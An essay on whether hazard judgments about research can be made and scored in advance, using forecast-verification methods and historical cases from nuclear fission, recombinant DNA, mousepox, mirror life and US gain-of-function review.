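# Can researchers tell in advance which AI research directions will prove dangerous?

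## What would count as a correct judgment that research is dangerous?

Researchers, funders and companies sometimes have to decide whether a line of research is too dangerous to pursue or publish. Virologists have argued for more than a decade about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and especially about experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. AI companies have withheld some models from the public for fear of misuse, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards outputs people prefer, and AI researchers disagree about whether it sped up the capabilities those safety researchers were worried about.

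In all of these cases people made hazard judgments, meaning judgments, made before anyone knows the outcome, that research will or will not lead to serious harm. A hazard judgment may concern a single experiment or model, or a whole research direction, which is a line of work with a shared method or aim. Much of the disputed work is dual-use research, which people do for a good purpose but whose results someone could use to do harm.

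The judgment "this is too dangerous" combines several claims, so checking it is harder than just waiting to see what happens.

### The claims inside a hazard judgment

Someone who says that a project is too dangerous to go ahead is claiming something like this:

1. The work will succeed.
2. The result can cause serious harm.
3. Someone will use it to do harm, or it will fail in a harmful way, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory.
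4. This work changes the outcome, compared with what other people would have done anyway.
5. The harm outweighs the benefit.

The case for stopping the project holds only if all five claims are true. A reviewer who is 80% sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% sure of all five. A decision to let the project proceed is easier to get right, because it is correct if any one of the claims is false, even if the reviewer doubted a different one.

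A judgment that research is dangerous includes a claim that people often skip, which is that the work changes the outcome. The work's counterfactual effect is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. This effect can be large or nil, however dangerous the result is. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a country that is far ahead of its rivals in weapons but can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its rivals have. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner, so the research makes the outcome worse. If the rivals had been about to invent the same weapons themselves, the weapons would be just as deadly, but the case for holding back would be much weaker.

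Weighing harm against benefit is partly a moral matter, so a record of outcomes cannot settle it alone. Stich's *The Recombinant DNA Debate* describes the dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, as fundamentally moral. The dispute also depended on facts, including some that nobody yet knew, such as how reliable the proposed containment facilities would be.

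A judgment can easily be right on one of these claims and wrong on another. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared the Soviets would use public encryption source code to break into US networks. That did not happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide material such as child sexual abuse images from the police.

The analysts were right that the code could help people do harm, but wrong about who would do it and how. They also seem to have been wrong about the balance of harm and benefit, given how much ordinary commerce now relies on encryption. Their judgment was correct if it was "publishing this code will lead to serious harm", but not if it was "the Soviets will get into our networks". Vague warnings are more likely to come true, which is a reason to give them less credit when they do.

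A judgment can also be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Many physicists joined the project to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom says this fear turned out to be unfounded but was reasonable given the information they had. Scoring judgments by their outcomes would capture only that the fear was unfounded.

### A three-stage test for misuse

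Goldstein and Sastry offer a way to check claims about deliberate misuse in three successive stages. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, the stages are plausibility, performance and observed use.

At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether X can do Y even once, usually by red-teaming (playing the attacker). If they fail, that is weaker evidence than it seems that X can't do Y, because models often have abilities that nobody has yet found how to draw out. One study, for example, found that a model did better when the prompt began with "Take a deep breath". Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest leaving a safety margin by counting the misuse as plausible if X comes close to doing Y and further training might close the gap.

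At the performance stage, researchers measure how well, reliably and cheaply X does Y, and above all whether it beats the tools that bad actors already have. In a 2023 exercise that drew attention from policymakers and journalists, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. But nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google, and follow-up studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. Field experiments sometimes get closer to real conditions. Two researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion.

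Observed use is what people do with X once they have it. Investigators want to know who uses it, for what, and how often. For example, testers might worry that terrorists will ask a model for a new chemical weapon, then discover that the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. The encryption analysts made this kind of mistake.

The test covers much of a hazard judgment about a finished system, but it leaves out accidents and benefits. Comparing X with existing tools helps estimate X's counterfactual effect, but does not show whether a rival would have released something just as good a month later. A more serious problem for anyone choosing what to work on is that every stage of the test requires X to exist, while a research direction often has to be judged years before there is anything to test.

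### Hits, misses and false alarms

Meteorologists have been scoring yes-or-no forecasts since the nineteenth century, and their vocabulary carries over well. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, its guide to checking forecasts, sorts them into four outcomes. For hazard judgments they look like this:

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
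|---|---|---|
| **Judged dangerous** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Judged safe** | Miss | Correct clearance |

Where the evidence does not allow any of the four, the case is unresolved.

WMO illustrates the scores with an invented year of rain forecasts: 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 dry days correctly forecast. The forecaster was right on 83% of days. Rain was forecast on 78% of the days when it rained, and 32% of the days with a rain forecast stayed dry. People who argue about reviewers tend to confuse these last two measures, but a reviewer can catch most of the dangerous projects and still be wrong about most of the projects they flag.

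How impressive any of this is depends on the base rate, the share of all projects of a kind that turn out dangerous (or, for the weather, the share of days with rain, here 29%). When the base rate is very low, high overall accuracy is almost no evidence of skill. In 1884 the American forecaster J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that critics replied within six months. According to the US weather agency NOAA, Finley had issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, and he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast no tornadoes. That figure implies that tornadoes occurred on only about 50 of those occasions, so at least about half of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. If dangerous projects are rare, a review board that approved everything would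 have similarly high accuracy.

However, false alarms are not always a sign of bad forecasting. WMO notes that when a miss has very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, it can make sense to warn too often on purpose. Whether this holds for research also depends on how serious the consequences of false alarms are.

Some forecasters give probabilities instead of a yes or a no, and for them the usual measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for the weather. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

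Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a reviewer gives four projects a 70%, 20%, 10% and 10% chance of causing serious harm, and only the first one does. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average is about 0.04. A colleague who said 25% for every project would score about 0.19. Someone who called all four certainly safe would score 0.25, the worst of the lot, despite being right about three of them. Forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe, and this was much of the score's appeal to Brier. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large.)

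Brier scores are also hard to interpret when the event is rare. If one project in a hundred is dangerous, a reviewer who always says "1%" gets a score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no skill. A reviewer's score should therefore be compared with the score earned by always forecasting the base rate. This kind of scoring also requires many numerical forecasts, whereas most hazard judgments are single statements in words.

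### Why the record is hard to score

A judgment that research is dangerous is harder to check than a weather forecast. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but people act on judgments of danger, and their actions change what there is to observe.

If a funder believes a warning and refuses the grant, nobody finds out what the project would have done, so the warning can't be counted as either correct or a false alarm. Projects that reviewers clear do go ahead, so those judgments get tested. The warnings that get tested are mostly those people ignored, perhaps because they were weaker. A tally of ignored warnings could therefore make the people who warn look less accurate than they are. Occasionally another group later does the work that was refused, which partly tests the warning, though defences may have changed by then.

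A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If a laboratory tightens its containment after a warning and no accident follows, the warning will look like a false alarm even though it may have worked. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim the same thing, so the claim is credible only if there is evidence that people took the precaution and that it blocked the particular route to harm the warning described.

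A correct warning can also look wrong because the harm has not happened yet or nobody has noticed it. Goldstein and Sastry expect that many malicious uses of AI go undetected, and point out that these may differ systematically from the ones that are detected. People who had no interest in one generation of a tool may also start using the next. A few years without known harm are therefore evidence of a false alarm but not proof, and the evidence is stronger the harder people have looked for the harm. A warning with no date can never be shown to be wrong, so it can't help measure how well researchers predict danger. Hospitals and airlines partly avoid these problems by recording near misses as well as accidents, which lets them learn about some dangers before anyone is hurt.

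Famous cases are a poor sample for measuring how often experts judge danger correctly. People remember research that experts approved and that ended in disaster, and panics that came to nothing, but they rarely write about a harmless grant that a committee correctly approved. Because those correct approvals are missing, a collection of well-known cases can show how judgments go wrong but not how often. Collecting more cases doesn't always help. Goldstein and Sastry cite research on cyber incidents which found that adding public cases can make the bias worse if the secret ones are different.

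### Information hazards and Collingridge's dilemma

Some cases are missing because people kept quiet about them, and they may have had good reason. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be enough to guide a capable team, and showing that something is possible can encourage imitators. Bostrom calls the broader danger that progress in a field leads to new capabilities with bad consequences a "development hazard", and this kind is the most relevant to judging a whole research direction.

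A warning about dangerous research can itself do harm. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where someone points to a dangerous possibility that was already public and so saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea also draw attention to its value. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, it became a bestseller. Bostrom's paper catalogues such hazards but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Still, they give people who have found something truly dangerous a motive to say nothing, so the public record may lack some of the most serious hazard judgments. The same worry arose in 1887, when, according to NOAA, General William Hazen stopped tornado forecasting because he believed the predictions would do more harm than the tornadoes.

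Timing makes the judgment harder still. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this is rarely the case. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes him as saying that early on, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", but once these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too much else depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to two causes. Young technologies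 keep changing, and their effects show only as people deploy them and scale them up.

Collingridge advised people to give up on prediction and prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Publication does badly by this standard because nobody can recall, for example, a genome sequence once it is online. Withholding is easier to reverse, since a company that holds back a model can release it next month.

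Croy objects that following this advice still requires some prediction. Keeping a decision easy to correct takes money and time, and to decide how much to spend, people need some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy thinks some prediction is usually possible, because people know something about the effects of most technologies before it is too late to act. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee far more about its effects than anyone could about those of the car in 1908. If Croy is right, hazard judgments should be more trustworthy the more closely the research resembles something whose effects people have already seen.

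## Were earlier scientists right when they raised alarms about their own fields?

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. His foresight seems to count against Croy's view, which implies that physicists should have had almost no chance of foreseeing these weapons because nobody had ever seen anything like them. Biologists have since raised alarms about recombinant DNA, altered viruses and mirror-image bacteria, but their record is more mixed.

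### Nuclear fission

Physicists had known since 1903 that atoms hold an enormous store of energy, because radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the long argument over whether anyone could release it. Many of the most famous physicists thought no one could. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein thought the effort fruitless. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed.

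Rutherford explained his reason in a later lecture. In the particle accelerators of the time, only about one proton in 100 million split a lithium nucleus. Each split released some 17 million electron volts, but every proton took a million electron volts to accelerate, so the machine used about six million times as much energy as the splits released. The calculation was right, but it applied only to accelerators. In the same lecture, Rutherford said that slow neutrons might open up new possibilities if someone could produce them using little energy. The Russian physicist Lev Landau had already said in 1934 that the missing requirement was a reaction that is started by a neutron and releases more neutrons.

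Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. Szilard eventually agreed with them. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he gave up after some failed experiments with indium, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly cancelled the withdrawal.

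Szilard then tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought caution meant assuming the reaction would work, while Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility. Fermi's 10% would earn a very bad Brier score of 0.81, but a single forecast can't show whether he was a bad forecaster. Rabi's point holds even if 10% was a sensible estimate.

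In March 1939 physicists at Columbia confirmed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could keep the secret.

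But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and the team expected someone else to publish first, making it harder for them to raise money for work on nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken news report that an American group had announced the same result. And they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the kind of bomb that physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. But nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare isotope uranium-235, and plutonium had not been discovered.

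In April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two groups of German physicists wrote to theirs. According to Weart, the publication set off official research programmes in both countries, which Szilard had wanted to avoid.

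Secrecy came a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but the head of the physics department took Szilard's side. That June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards plutonium without realising what it was. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he and a few colleagues were deciding, without government involvement, which American fission papers the public could see.

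Weart thinks withholding the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they never got enough of. No one knows what they would have done with the correct figure, but withholding it may have blocked a specific route to harm.

Szilard's alarm proved correct, and the confident dismissals proved wrong, although Rutherford had limited his to the means then available. Szilard was wrong, however, about who would build the bomb first. He feared that Germany would, but the United States did, after he had helped alert its government through Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939.

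### Recombinant DNA

Szilard tried to keep his field quiet, but the molecular biologists who worried about theirs in the 1970s published their concerns. The concerns began in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford University to object to his plan to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

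Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer or other diseases. The eleven signatories, several of whom were doing such work themselves, said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and admitted that waiting would delay some worthwhile science. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that every laboratory complied.

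In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a day-by-day account. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked members of the panel on bacteria to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. He and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. On the other side, the biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone there believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

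Participants at the meeting agreed to resume most work under safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the original letter. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without the restrictions that the panel on bacteria had proposed, and Cohen objected to voting on a text he had not seen.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the agreement into rules in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside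 the laboratory.

The NIH then relaxed the rules in stages. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth dismissed the idea that K-12 might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. At the end of 1978 the NIH issued looser rules with a procedure for changing them again, and it loosened them twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

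Berg and Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, concluded twenty years later that the scientists who saw no risk had been right, which would make the letter a false alarm. By then researchers had done millions of experiments, many of them inconceivable in 1975, without any documented hazard to public health.

A defender of the letter could say that nothing went wrong because the containment worked. This is hard to believe, since the NIH dropped most of the containment and still nothing went wrong. Some high schools now teach the experiments. Relaxing the rules was in effect a test of the warning, and the warning failed it. (The test did not cover everything, as the 1982 rules still required advance review of certain experiments.)

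The better argument for the precaution is political. In 1977 members of Congress considered bills ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium, but none passed. Berg and Singer argue that scientists benefited from being open and careful, because officials adopted rules that were strict at first but could be loosened as evidence came in. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the scientists' restraint. Their letter also helped start the public quarrel. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" before it died down.

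So the letter was a false alarm, but the decision to pause still looks reasonable given how little was known about the danger. Its signers asked only for a delay until someone had looked into the danger, and the moratorium lasted about seven months. The decision was also close to what Collingridge would advise, since the NIH could undo the rules and did.

### Mousepox

The Asilomar conference focused mainly on accidents. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to make weapons, because an international treaty already prohibited biological weapons. An Australian experiment published in early 2001 turned attention to misuse.

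Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts how researchers trying to develop a contraceptive to control rodent populations added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many of the mice, including genetically resistant mice and mice the researchers had immunised. The worry was that someone could use the same approach to make other poxviruses, including smallpox, deadlier.

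The researchers had not set out to make mousepox more lethal, and the result became a standard example of a dangerous surprise. But the immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001) that earlier published work on the added gene and on how mice fight off mousepox already pointed to the outcome. They may well be right, but they wrote after the result was public, when it was much easier to pick out the papers that mattered. The virus's increased lethality also seems easier to predict than its ability to defeat immunisation, which was the more alarming finding.

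No attack based on the experiment has come to light in the 25 years since. The decision to let the project go ahead therefore counts as correct so far, but this was partly luck, since nobody had cleared the virus it produced.

### Mirror life

Scientists warned about mirror life long before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

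In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, urged scientists not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. The 38 authors included researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project.

They argued that many immune defences would probably fail against reversed molecules, because immune systems detect and destroy microbes largely by recognising the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria would fail for the same reason. If a mirror bacterium could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists did not trust built-in safety features to prevent this. They also thought little would be lost by stopping,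 because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell.

Critics of a ban say it is premature. Even the scientists who raised the alarm thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, which leaves time to learn more. It might also starve, the critics say, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Those who raised the alarm reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that ordinary bacteria can live on them. Chemists also fear that a broad ban would cover their work on mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. The scientists who raised the alarm had not asked anyone to stop that work, so this objection is about where to draw the line. Drawing it gets harder as chemists build more of the parts that a mirror cell would need.

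By December 2026 no laboratory had announced a mirror bacterium, and the US government had included mirror life in a ban on research funding. The warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted, and it may never be if everyone heeds it. Researchers can still check parts of it safely, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The timing also fits Collingridge's advice, because there is no mirror-life industry yet and few people would have to change their plans.

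### What made some dangers foreseeable

Szilard could foresee the bomb because he understood most of the physical mechanism. He knew that atoms store energy, that neutrons can enter a nucleus, and that a reaction releasing more neutrons than it used would grow by itself. He didn't know which element would do it, and he spent five years pursuing the wrong ones. After Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in uranium, the danger depended on whether the reaction released neutrons, which could be tested in a laboratory. Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed that it did in one afternoon, using equipment Zinn had already built and a gram of rented radium. Reasonable physicists could ignore Szilard before the discovery of fission, but afterwards Fermi and Joliot-Curie worked out the possibility of a chain reaction for themselves, and the debate turned to how soon a bomb might come and what to do about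 it.

The biologists of 1974 had a list of things that might go wrong, but they were far from having a complete mechanism. To start an epidemic, the E. coli strain K-12 would have had to survive in people's guts, keep its new DNA, make something harmful with it and spread. Each step was imaginable, but hardly anyone had data on them, and the whole sequence turned out to be very unlikely. Some of the relevant knowledge was held by people like Anderson, who studied infections rather than genes. If Müllbacher and Lobigs are right, the mousepox team could also have found a warning in the immunology journals. In both cases it would have been worth asking specialists from a neighbouring field, who would have made the Asilomar scientists less worried and the mousepox researchers more worried.

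A known mechanism is less useful for ruling out a danger, because showing that known methods won't work provides little evidence about methods nobody has found yet. Rutherford understood very well why accelerators would never produce useful energy, but when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine," physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before and had barely begun to use it.

As with fission, the warning about mirror life rests partly on well-established science, since the claim that many natural defences would fail is based on chemistry. The claim that a mirror organism would thrive outside a laboratory is much less certain, and the fears about recombinant DNA in K-12 were wrong on this point. But K-12 had to cope with immune systems and predators that could recognise it, and a mirror bacterium might not. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether it could find enough to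 eat.

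## What has gain-of-function review caught, and what has it missed?

At Asilomar, scientists who worked with recombinant DNA judged its dangers mostly among themselves, but the US government now does much of that job for gain-of-function research on pathogens. Its advisers and officials have had to decide which papers scientists should publish and which experiments the government should fund, and in July 2026 they banned federal funding for whole categories of work.

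### The ferret experiments

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. People sometimes catch H5N1 from birds, but it has never spread efficiently between people. About half the people with confirmed infections have died, although many mild cases probably go uncounted.

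Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, explains why researchers do these experiments. Laboratories can read the genome of every bird flu sample they collect, but they don't know which mutations to look for until someone learns what the mutations do. Fouchier's team found that a handful of mutations let the virus spread through the air. It spread less well than the 2009 pandemic flu. None of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, but it could kill ferrets when the researchers put large doses directly into their windpipes.

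Late in 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that journals print the papers without some of the details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that early in 2012 officials called the board to a meeting near Washington and gave its members new drafts of the papers. A foreign government considered one draft so dangerous that nobody could post it or attach it to an email. By then redaction was no longer realistic, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

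Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, and Francis Collins, the head of NIH, argued for publication. The board voted to publish both papers in full. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument convincing, but he remembers wondering afterwards, "what if something bad does happen?"

Nobody has reported a harmful use of either paper in the 14 years since, so the advice to redact looks like a false alarm so far, and the vote to publish looks correct. Both judgments could still change, because ordering DNA and building a virus from it has become much easier since 2012, and instructions that few people could follow then may be useful to more people now.

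The board judged only whether the papers should be published. By the time its members saw them, the altered viruses already existed and could escape. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed about a year later. Meanwhile, officials began writing rules for reviewing projects before the government funded them.

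### The 2014 pause

A series of laboratory accidents in 2014 led to the next push for tighter control. In June, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom at NIH. Then news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that laboratories could be trusted with such experiments.

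That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that have caused deadly outbreaks in people. NIH told researchers to stop 18 projects, and at least seven of them soon resumed. Some of those seven may have been stopped correctly, since agency heads could also grant exceptions for urgent work.

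Undark found other halted projects that seem to have been clear false alarms. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he says he wasn't proposing to make a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois lost a few months of work on a flu strain he describes as low-risk. These are the researchers' own accounts, but officials later classed some of the halted projects as low-risk.

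Nobody can now work out exactly how accurate the pause was. According to Gounder, researchers who serve Congress could not establish with certainty which of 36 listed projects NIH had paused. By one account, records of individual reviews have also gone missing. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, says NIH officials asked him in 2020 for copies of research records they had supposedly reviewed years before. They "didn't know where the documents were", he said, according to a summary published with the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Unclassified Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026).

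### Four referrals in seven years

In 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance for reviewing that subset in January 2017. That December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own version and lifted the pause. No other department ever set up such a review.

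For research at universities, it worked roughly like this:

1. The applicant's own institution checked the safety of the work, and outside scientists assessed the proposal and noted any biological hazards.
2. If NIH wanted to fund the proposal, its staff went through a checklist of risks.
3. A committee at NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, decided whether the proposal needed department-level review. If it did, the applicants could go through with the review, change or drop the risky part, or submit a different proposal.
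4. An HHS group, whose members remained anonymous, weighed the risks, benefits and safety plans and made a recommendation.

By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the HHS group, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three became acceptable for funding after changes or cuts, and the fourth went unfunded. For two of the four, the group suggested ways to lower the risks and raise the benefits, but found no safer method that would answer the same question.

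The unfunded project is presumably one that a scientist described anonymously to Undark. The team planned to use a weakened version of the original COVID-19 virus to study why certain mutations, already seen in nature, helped the virus spread. They thought the weakened virus could not compete with the strains already in circulation. They applied in February 2022. Outside experts thought the work deserved funding, but NIH insisted on department-level review, and the team spent more than a year in discussions with officials before submitting its final documents. In July 2024 the review group rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

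If this was the fourth project, the review's only refusal was partly a result of its own slowness. That refusal can't count as a clear case of the review catching dangerous research. The three modified projects can't either, because they never went ahead in their original form.

Four referrals in more than seven years isn't necessarily too few, even though NIH was supporting some 200 to 300 projects a year with the especially dangerous microbes and toxins covered by its dual-use rules. Most work with a dangerous microbe doesn't make it more dangerous, and Imperiale thinks only a handful of American laboratories do the riskiest kind of research. Some scientists also avoided it. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, cut back her work on dangerous pathogens after the 2014 accidents. In 2017 university safety officers brought police to her laboratory to confiscate some weakened bird flu viruses.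 She says the university later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous.

However, the rules made it easy to avoid a referral. An experiment needed department-level review only if researchers expected it to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Viruses taken straight from nature did not count, however dangerous they were, and there were exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. An experiment like the one that produced the killer mousepox virus would not have been referred, because nobody expected that result. Applicants who learned that their proposal needed review could also remove the part that triggered it. That may have made the research safer, but the count of referrals does not include those cases.

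NSABB decided in 2023 that the definition was "too narrow" and that reviewers might overlook some risky research. It wanted moderate or high transmissibility or virulence to be enough to meet the definition, and it wanted the blanket exemptions removed. Outsiders can't tell whether NIAID's committee was letting dangerous projects through, because HHS hasn't published what the committee declined to refer. GAO asked HHS to release more about its risk reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

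### The Wuhan grant

The best-known alleged miss is a project that never reached department-level review. In 2014 NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York, to study how bat coronaviruses might infect people. NIAID paid EcoHealth about $3.75 million over five years, and EcoHealth passed $598,611 of that to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

The Wuhan researchers took a bat virus that could already infect human cells and replaced its spike protein, the part that attaches to a cell, with spikes from other bat coronaviruses. Changing only the spike let them find out what each one did. Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* (2021) reports that the new viruses could infect cells carrying the human receptor. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of US biosafety policy, called the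 work "unequivocally, gain-of-function research".

NIH replied that the official definition did not cover the work. It said in 2021 that nobody had shown that these bat viruses infect people, so the experiments were not enhancing a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ebright and NIH could both be right. The researchers gave viruses new combinations of traits, which is gain-of-function research in the ordinary sense, but the rules applied only to a much smaller group of experiments. It also matters whether the new viruses were more infectious or virulent than the original virus, rather than just able to infect the same cells.

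The way NIH reached its decision is harder to defend. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the internal discussion in 2016, when the funding pause was still in force. The grant's managers noticed the proposed experiments and sent them to a committee that was screening for gain-of-function work. Together they decided that the pause did not apply, relying largely on assurances from EcoHealth, the group they were supposed to be checking.

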